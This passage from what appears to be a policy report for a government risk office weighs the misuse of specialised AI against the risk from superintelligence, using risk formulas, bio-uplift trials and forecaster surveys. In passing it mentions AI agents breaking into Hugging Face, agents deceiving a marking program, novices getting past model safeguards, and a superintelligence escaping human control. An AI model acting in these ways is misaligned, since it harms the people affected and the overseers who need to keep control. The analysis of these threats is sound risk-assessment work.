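He then considers a far more murderous superintelligence, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and points out that it would be as dangerous as 50,000 such biologists. He takes this as support for his conclusion, but adding this superintelligence to his first example would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. By his own formula, the superintelligence is unimportant only if there are already well over 50,000 dangerous people.

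Sotos counts about 180,000 scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and suggests that anyone with such knowledge might be able to create a plague that ends civilisation. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median time civilisation would last is 3.8 years, and adding the murderous superintelligence would reduce it only to about 3. If those figures had been right since 2015, civilisation would have had about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until now. Its survival is some evidence, though not proof, that far fewer people have the ability or that they are less likely to use it. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative.

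### Four assumptions behind the small number

The formula treats *q* as independent of *N*, although both depend on the same equipment. If laboratories become cheaper and more automated, more people can misuse them, and so can a machine. Suppose *q* rises from 1% to 20% as the number of people grows from 1,000 to 10,000. The risk added by the superintelligence then rises from 0.9 to 7.4 percentage points, whereas the table, with *q* fixed, shows it falling to 0.37.

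A superintelligence could also change what other people can do. If 1,000 people had access to an obedient one and it doubled each person's chance of causing a collapse, the risk would rise from 9.5% to 18.1%. That increase is nearly ten times the risk the system adds by acting alone. If it instead helped build defences that halved each person's chance, the total risk would fall to 5.8%, even including the 1% chance that the system itself caused the collapse. The formula omits both effects, although each is larger than the one it measures.

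It also requires a single value for *p*, which nobody knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that *p* is 0.0001 and a 50% chance that it is practically zero, perhaps because no microbe could end civilisation. With 50,000 people, the superintelligence adds almost nothing to the risk in the first case but one percentage point in the second, if it has some other means of causing a collapse. The average is about 0.5 points, roughly 75 times the figure in the table. Anyone unsure of *p* should therefore be slow to conclude that a superintelligence would add no risk.

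Finally, Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation and human extinction as the same outcome. Survivors of a plague might rebuild over several centuries, but an AI system that had taken control could prevent people from ever regaining it. Two events with the same probability might therefore do very different amounts of harm.

The model is still useful for showing that risks overlap, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence is unimportant. The answer depends mainly on how many people AI makes dangerous, which researchers have started to measure.

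### From designs on a screen to work in a laboratory

Swoboda and colleagues recount the best-known demonstration of the harm narrow AI could do. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a system built to design medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. A program that can identify harmful molecules can help people find them as well as avoid them.

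The experiment is good evidence that a narrow system can be dangerous without planning, general knowledge or aims of its own. However, the system produced designs, which someone would have to make, test and deliver before they could hurt anyone. The researchers were also experts who knew what to ask for and how to interpret the results.

The same limits apply to *biological design tools*, which are narrow systems that propose or evaluate proteins and other biological molecules. Sotos describes designing a biological weapon as a search through an astronomical number of possibilities, nearly all of them useless. Software that narrows the search helps both vaccine makers and weapon makers. He expects attackers to gain more, because they can choose one target and ignore safety, while defenders have to prepare for everything and avoid harming patients. But better designs are of little use to someone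 who can't do the laboratory work.

General models can help with more of the steps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little experience in the field. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the tests, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

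The result looks very different in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The novices spent eight weeks on tasks that simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The developers' safety filters were off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

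A headline might report that AI made no difference, but the trial can't show that. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit:

- On growing cells, the easiest of the main tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
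- When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them.
- A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better AI doesn't explain the difference. Hands-on skill probably explains much of it. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. Novices also struggled to recognise wrong answers. Participants in both studies seem not to have used the AI well, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them.

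Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment, which made the job easier than it would be in reality. But the trial didn't test trained biologists, who could spot the models' mistakes, or newer systems built for biology, which make fewer mistakes. The office should treat the trial as evidence about what held novices back in 2025, and ask for it to be repeated as models improve.

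Even a modest benefit could matter more than the superintelligence in the simplified calculation. If AI increased the number of dangerous people from 1,000 to 1,400, the risk of collapse would rise from 9.5% to 13.1%, about four times the increase from adding the superintelligence. The trial doesn't show that AI has this effect, since succeeding at a laboratory task is much easier than ending civilisation, but it does show why the office needs to know whether the benefit is closer to 1.4 times or to none.

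### Attacks without a laboratory

Attacking computers doesn't require handling cells or buying chemicals, so a person with a capable model faces fewer obstacles. Existing systems are already strong in this area. The AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were all general systems. These cases therefore belong in the register's entry for general systems short of superintelligence, even though the harm resembles the misuse of a specialised tool.

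It is less clear that such a cyberattack could end civilisation. Sotos lists the loss of internet-connected systems among the existential threats and cites ransomware attacks that paralysed the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States in 2021. But he calls this threat debatable, because people managed well enough without depending on the internet in 1995. A society that has thrown away its paper records and manual controls might manage less well, but restoring a computer network is easier than ending a pandemic. A cyberattack is more likely to be catastrophic if society is already fragile.

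### When small disruptions add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligence or similar system suddenly overwhelms humanity, with an *accumulative* one. An accumulative catastrophe doesn't require a superintelligent system, because many smaller AI problems could weaken society over the years until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

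Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to know what is true, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can attack essential services through poorly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack causes blackouts on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official instructions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

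Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario ends with institutions failing. The damage also comes mainly from how the problems interact. Suppose a severe blackout normally has a 1% chance of causing a lasting breakdown, and each of five weaknesses doubles that chance. An official who assesses each weakness separately would find that it adds one percentage point and predict a total of 6%, but with all five present the chance is 32%. Correcting any one of them would cut it to 16%, so governments would have several ways to reduce the danger.

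To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a crisis can spread around the world, but it also shows that connected societies can share data, develop vaccines within a year and recover. Her scenario therefore has to explain why recovery fails everywhere, and it does so mainly through the wars at its end.

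Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it is more realistic than a story about a single machine, and she recommends computer simulations and better monitoring. Those would help, but she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a society was close to collapse. Until they do, almost any bad news about AI could seem to confirm the theory.

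Her scenario is a thought experiment with no probability assigned to it. It is useful because it shows that scoring each problem separately in a risk register can miss a catastrophe. She suggests that a central body oversee the most advanced models and that regulators in different sectors share information about how AI problems combine, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

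### Whether human weakness is the real problem

Sotos worries about malicious people, and Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on poor decisions by many governments and companies. Some critics conclude that we should concentrate on human failings and leave superintelligence alone. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for example, blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as an argument from human frailty:

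1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. We already have good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step, because researchers who work separately might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing, the first step doesn't help us decide what to do. The advice is useful only if someone identifies the particular failings that matter, and that may require studying how a superintelligence could go wrong.

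They also question whether people can overcome these failings in time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most prominent AI researchers, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly mistaken. If experts can't agree whether there is a problem, relying on better human judgement alone as a safeguard is risky.

The reply is convincing about the conclusion, but the argument does contain a useful point. OpenAI restarted its agents in July before it understood what they had been doing, which was an ordinary human mistake with an advanced system. A rule requiring an independent check before a restart would have been worth having whether the system was a modest agent or a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues' suggestion to simply work on both problems is weaker, because the risk office has a fixed budget and has to know how much each extra unit of work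 would achieve.

### Many specialised services instead of one mind

All these arguments depend on separating specialised systems from a superintelligence, a separation Eric Drexler questions in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects to the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal. He suggests that a large collection of AI services could together provide general intelligence. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others develop better AI. In his account, agents are only one kind of product that such a collection could offer.

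Each service does a limited job with limited time and resources. A company could combine services to do almost anything a superintelligence could, without building a system that pursued a lasting goal of its own. If this worked, people could have many of the benefits of superintelligence with much less risk of losing control.

AI has developed differently so far, with companies mostly training a few large general models and adapting them to particular jobs, which is cheaper than training a separate model for every task. Drexler's idea still applies to how companies use those models, because they can give each copy a narrow job and restrict what it can access.

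The difficulty is deciding who connects the services. Suppose a project needs ten services that each take an hour, and a person spends two working days checking each result before passing it to the next service. The project takes almost four working weeks, nearly all of it spent on human checking. If a general model coordinates the services instead, the project takes ten hours. Companies would have a strong reason to switch, and the collection of services would then be an agent.

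The office therefore can't assess such a collection by examining each service separately. Together the services might amount to a superintelligence, whatever the company calls them. The office should also ask whether a person still chooses the next step and has enough time to refuse.

### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments should keep AI as a tool. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties can be extremely useful and remain under human control. But a system with all three at or above the level of the best people could replace us, and he doubts that anyone could control it.

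He proposes legal limits on the computing power developers may use to train AI and to run it. Developers who combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Those who built more limited systems could avoid this liability. He believes that tools could still transform medicine, science and education, and that they create "risks we can govern".

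Aguirre recommends specialised systems as the safer path, while Sotos considers them the greatest danger, but they are mostly answering different questions. Aguirre asks whether people would stay in control, and a tool that acts only when someone uses it is clearly safer in that respect. Sotos asks how many people could cause a catastrophe, and making powerful tools widely available could increase that number.

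The table shows which properties the main examples depend on.

| Route to harm | Needs broad ability? | Acts on its own? | Needs skill above experts? | Needs a malicious user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug-design program proposes poisons | No | No | No, though it helps | Yes |
| A chatbot coaches a novice in a laboratory | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | To some extent | Yes | No | No |
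| Small disruptions add up to a collapse | No | Not necessarily | No | Only for some of the disruptions |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Aguirre's plan deals best with the last row. Strict liability for systems with all three properties would do little about the first row, because a drug-design program has only one of them. A limit on computing power might also miss such a program, since a specialised model can be small. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the largest AI models in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be just as disruptive. He was right about small models, though the veto also spared the state's AI companies a burden.

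Aguirre would regulate other systems in proportion to their risk, so his plan allows controls on dangerous tools. The harder problem is keeping tools from becoming agents. After a developer sells a general model that only answers questions, a customer could turn it into an agent by giving it access to a computer and adding a simple program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step.

### What generality adds

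A general system can help with every step of a job. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each, which gives about a 0.24% chance of completing all five. A narrow tool that makes one step certain raises the overall chance to 0.81%. A general assistant that isn't excellent at anything, but increases the chance of completing each step from 30% to 50%, raises the overall chance to 3.1%.

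The laboratory trial hasn't confirmed this advantage. If AI had made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of the three main tasks, and the gains had multiplied, people would have been about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated the figure at only 1.3, with a plausible range up to 2.35. Some steps may depend so heavily on practical skill that advice hardly helps, which would limit the gain across the whole sequence. The advantage should be larger in work done entirely on a computer.

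A general system can also operate specialised tools. A protein-design program is of little use to someone who doesn't understand its output, but a general model could run the program, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Since some models scored higher alone than with a novice's help, the person may already be the weaker partner in this kind of work. An existing tool can therefore become more dangerous without being changed, so the office should reassess its list of specialised tools whenever general models learn to use them.

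The largest difference is that a general agent can cause harm that nobody wanted. A drug-design program might give a wrong answer, but it won't attack anyone on its own, so the number of malicious people with access to it limits the deliberate harm. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a dangerous tool and one person in 100,000 would misuse it. The expected number of attackers is 0.1, and screening users could reduce that further. If a company runs a general agent a million times and one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, it should expect ten incidents, even if background checks ensure that every customer is honest.

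## Adding probability and timing

The comparison so far covers what each kind of system could do. To rank its two entries, the risk office also has to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might happen.

### The office's calculation

The office begins with invented figures so that its staff can see which of them matter most. It considers the next ten years. It gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving in that time and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people:

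0.30 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 120 million

For misuse of specialised AI, it assumes a 10% chance of an attack that kills 20 million people:

0.10 × 20 million = 2 million

The expected loss from superintelligence is therefore 60 times larger. A sceptical colleague accepts the figures for misuse but gives superintelligence only a 2% chance of arriving, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. She gets an expected loss of 160,000 for superintelligence, so she ranks misuse first, with an expected loss more than 12 times larger.

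The staff can make progress without settling this disagreement. Superintelligence ranks first whenever the combined probability of arrival and catastrophe exceeds 2 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.025%. The office's figures give a combined probability of 1.5%, and the sceptic's give 0.002%. Assuming the 30% chance of arrival, misuse would rank first only if the chance of catastrophe after arrival were below about 0.08%.

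The threshold depends just as much on the misuse figures. If the attack killed one million people instead of 20 million, the expected loss from misuse would be 100,000, and superintelligence would rank first even on the sceptic's figures. The calculation also counts deaths alone. A future in which everyone survives but AI systems decide what happens to them would count as no loss, so the office has to record loss of control separately.

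### People not yet born

These figures cover only people alive today. Roughly 130 million people are born each year, so if humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years at that rate, extinction would also prevent 130 billion future lives. Adding them to the eight billion raises the sceptic's expected loss for superintelligence from 160,000 to about 2.8 million, which is more than her expected loss for misuse, without any change in her probabilities.

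This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If other dangers give humanity a 1% chance of ending each year, its expected future is about a century, or 13 billion births, and the sceptic's figure rises only to 420,000. If misuse had even a 0.001% chance of ending humanity, counting the 1,000-year future would add about 1.4 million to the misuse entry and put it back in first place.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss to anyone. An office that answers to living voters can reasonably report the figure for people alive today first, then the figure that includes future generations, so ministers can see how much the ranking depends on this question.

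### Pascal's mugging

As the imagined future gets larger, a smaller probability is enough for it to outweigh everything else. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* criticises people who would devote themselves to a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings. That chance has an expected value of 1,000 lives, but nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-sextillion probability from a probability a million times smaller.

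Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that it is a finite version of Pascal's argument for believing in God. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised reward faster than your doubt grows. Someone who always maximised expected value would eventually hand over the wallet.

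Critics think the case for prioritising superintelligence works the same way. The usual reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that the problem is unlikely to arise for risks of one in ten or one in a hundred, or even a few orders of magnitude lower. Other things being equal, a risk that is a thousand times less likely is a thousand times less promising to work on, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it. The post suggests one in ten billion as a reasonably Pascalian probability, which is far below the sceptic's combined figure of one in 50,000.

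This reply convinces only people who already accept the probabilities. Many critics care less about how small the number is than about where it came from, because someone who invents a probability can always invent a larger one. The office is partly protected against this because it counts only living people, which limits the stakes to eight billion lives and puts the threshold at one in 4,000. The staff would have good reason to distrust the result if superintelligence ranked first only after they had added trillions of future people. They still need evidence from outside the office that the combined probability is above that threshold.

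### When forecasters expect very capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

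The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% rather than 50%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The definition is stricter than this report's definition of AGI but falls short of superintelligence, since outperforming 90% of professionals is easier than far exceeding the best of them.

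The research project AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, the even-odds date was 2098.

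Those answers contradict each other. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large, though wording may explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey. National plans based on the same profession's answers could therefore differ by half a century, depending on which question they used.

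Other definitions cause similar trouble. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the question about the first general AI system requires the system to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had already automated most office work. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding objects to an older survey that asked when machines could do "most human professions". Most people used to be farmers, and people move into new jobs as machines take over old ones, so the standard keeps changing.

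The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter forecasts and gives a simple model that anyone can check.

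The model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates a factor of 2 and assumes that the extra speed, which is the factor minus 1, doubles every five months. He expects an Automated Coder to correspond to a factor of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present factor is only 1.2, the extra speed starts at 0.2 and the growth takes 33 months. A reader who thinks current tools help much less than programmers claim would expect the Automated Coder only about a year later, unless they also rejected the doubling time.

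These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down. The office has to allow for regulation, accidents and wars in its 30%, so it can't copy AI Futures' dates directly. An Automated Coder also isn't a superintelligence, and the time between the two depends on whether AI research would speed itself up.

Few surveys ask about superintelligence by name. The news site Cybernews ran one in October 2026, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes. About a fifth of respondents expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and about an eighth thought it might take more than 25. Nearly 6% thought it already existed, so some of them must have applied a very low standard. Only 103 researchers took part, so the results are too weak to use as an input.

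### How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

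| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so 2% by 2050 implies an expected loss of at least 16 million lives. But the institute's question also covers catastrophes that people cause with AI, such as an engineered plague, so some of the 16 million belong under misuse rather than superintelligence.

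AI Impacts asked how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the question with no deadline. The median in 2023 was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents get different versions of the question, such as one limited to the next hundred years, and that in 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. This suggests that the wording had little effect on the median. Multiplying 10% by eight billion would still not give the expected number of deaths, because the question includes futures in which people survive without power.

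Researchers often call their personal estimates "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that there is no scientific way to determine it. Four recent examples concern human extinction:

| Person | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A decade | None |
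| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | A decade | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None stated | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hinton's figure comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, which also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger and mocks the habit of making up such numbers. The other two appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Hinton's estimate is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 1%, and Williams's to about 33%. Part of that difference arises because Williams assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down.

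Estimates also change as people repeat them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. His phrase could cover a dictatorship or a collapse that most people survive, so an official who used 25% as the probability of eight billion deaths would probably overstate Amodei's view.

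Forecasts of misuse have the same problem. In a study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so a wave of computer crime could qualify without killing anyone. The study is evidence that experts take misuse seriously, but it can't support the office's assumption of a 10% chance of 20 million deaths.

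### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the discussion began. People who attend such events are probably more worried than others. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and about 10% replied. The survey probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, because it drew its list from journals and conferences where they now publish less. People at these companies have seen the newest systems, but they also have commercial reasons to describe those systems as powerful.

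Selection doesn't explain everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters with a record of accuracy on other subjects. Both groups answered the same question with access to each other's arguments, so the more than 150-fold difference reflects a real disagreement about how the world works.

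Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of those forecasts are for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict when they say superintelligence is imminent.

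AI models aren't a neutral source either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median. But the models learned from what people have written, including reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the surveys.

### Whether anyone can forecast this

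Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are intuitions presented as measurements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government can justify limiting people's freedom on that basis. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

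*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who is right about AI progress. Verbal estimates are much vaguer. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as saying he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Some readers might take that to mean 1% and others 50%. That month he put the risk at 4% within a year, a figure an official can compare with other risks.

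Forecasters are easiest to hold accountable on questions that resolve soon. In April the institute's panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached three hours and six minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. This suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The result is weak evidence of how well the same people can judge the risk of extinction, and no one could score an extinction forecast that came true.

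Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no survey can justify a precise figure. But the office still has to make a judgement, even if it refuses to use probabilities. Given the office's figures for misuse, an official who ranks misuse first is acting as if the combined probability for superintelligence were below one in 4,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons is most persuasive when a measure is expensive or restricts what people may do. A ministry doesn't need a reliable p(doom) to justify paying a few people to test AI systems, but it would need much stronger evidence to ban a system.

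### Mistakes in combining the numbers

Some sceptics argue that catastrophe requires a long series of events and won't happen if any one of them fails to occur. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as systems become more complex. This doesn't answer the sceptics, because present harm doesn't show that every step towards extinction is likely. A better answer would address how the steps depend on each other.

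Suppose five steps each have a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. Now suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is hard to control and governments respond badly, so each step has a 90% chance. In the other, each has a 10% chance. Every step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is almost 30%, because the steps tend to happen together.

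The Forecasting Research Institute's results show this kind of dependence. Experts think a catastrophe is about 12 times as likely by 2030, and five times as likely by 2050, if progress is rapid, partly because society has less time to adapt. The office therefore has to multiply the chance of superintelligence by the risk *given* superintelligence. If it multiplied its 30% chance of superintelligence by the experts' overall 2% risk by 2050, it would count the possibility of slow progress twice, and the result would be too low.

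Dependence can also create false confidence. AI Futures predicted when an Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using the length of coding tasks, programmers' speed and company revenue. The three methods gave almost the same date, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he guessed the inputs for all three methods, which also share a model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

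The expected losses being compared must cover the same period as well. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 gives an expected loss of 9.6 million, while the misuse figure of 2 million covers only ten years. If the expected loss from misuse stayed at 2 million a decade until 2100, the total would be nearly 15 million, about one and a half times the sceptics' figure.

Reporting one number also hides how much people disagree. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The two averages differ more than sixfold, and neither matches what anyone believed. If half of the office's staff accept the 120 million figure and half accept 160,000, the average of 60 million makes superintelligence look like the clear priority, and the minister would not learn that half the staff think misuse should come first. A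 better report would give both figures, the threshold of 0.025% and people's reasons for putting the probability above or below it.

### Whether it is too early to act

Researchers also disagree about timing. Some say it is too early to worry about superintelligence, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. They also discuss the computer scientist Michael Littman's objection that designing specific safeguards now is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

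Littman's objection was stronger when he made it in 2015. Researchers can now experiment on general agents that deceive a marking program or break into another company. He may still be right about safeguards that only work on systems far beyond today's, because nobody can test those yet.

Suppose useful preparations take eight years, the office can start now or wait five years, and superintelligence has a 4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. There is a 28% chance that it arrives within eight years, before the office is ready in either case. There is a 59% chance that it arrives after 13 years or never, so the office would be ready even if it waited. In the remaining 13% of cases, the office would be ready only if it started now. That is a substantial risk, but the office could accept it if early work would mostly be out of date in five years. Training specialists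 and building the ability to test AI systems should keep their value longer than rules written for a particular model.

### From the size of a risk to the value of extra work

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor argues for starting early. He thinks machines have a decent chance of surpassing human intelligence this century, "above 15%" even on conservative assumptions. If AI research stalled, people might eventually copy a human brain onto a computer and run many fast copies to do the research. Anyone who considers superintelligence very unlikely therefore has to be confident that both approaches will fail. Someone who was 90% confident that each will fail, and treated the two as independent, would still have to accept a 19% chance that at least one succeeds.

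Gloor gives AI priority because he thinks a superintelligence would probably be better than people at preserving itself and its goals. Influencing those goals before anyone builds it could therefore affect the future for a very long time. He thinks this should appeal both to people who want the best possible future and to those, like himself, who mainly want to prevent suffering on a vast scale. If he is right, extra work on AI would have unusually lasting effects, so his argument does not rest only on the size of the risk.

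Vinding, who shares Gloor's concern with suffering, agrees that people should prepare for high-stakes outcomes, but objects that this conclusion is much broader than "work on AI". Someone can accept that technology will shape the future without believing that the goals of a few AI systems will determine it. Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Vinding replies that most of that ability lies in machines, energy supplies and culture. For example, if everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, their cars wouldn't go any faster. He adds that many machines already reach 15% to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so engineers can double that efficiency at most twice.

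Vinding's examples are a good reason to doubt that a cleverer system would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy. They are weaker against Gloor's main point, because a system could gain control of existing machines without making any of them more efficient. Vinding is more convincing when he argues that time spent on AI isn't available for other serious risks, including some nobody has thought of yet. He wants more research into what deserves priority before people commit to one answer.

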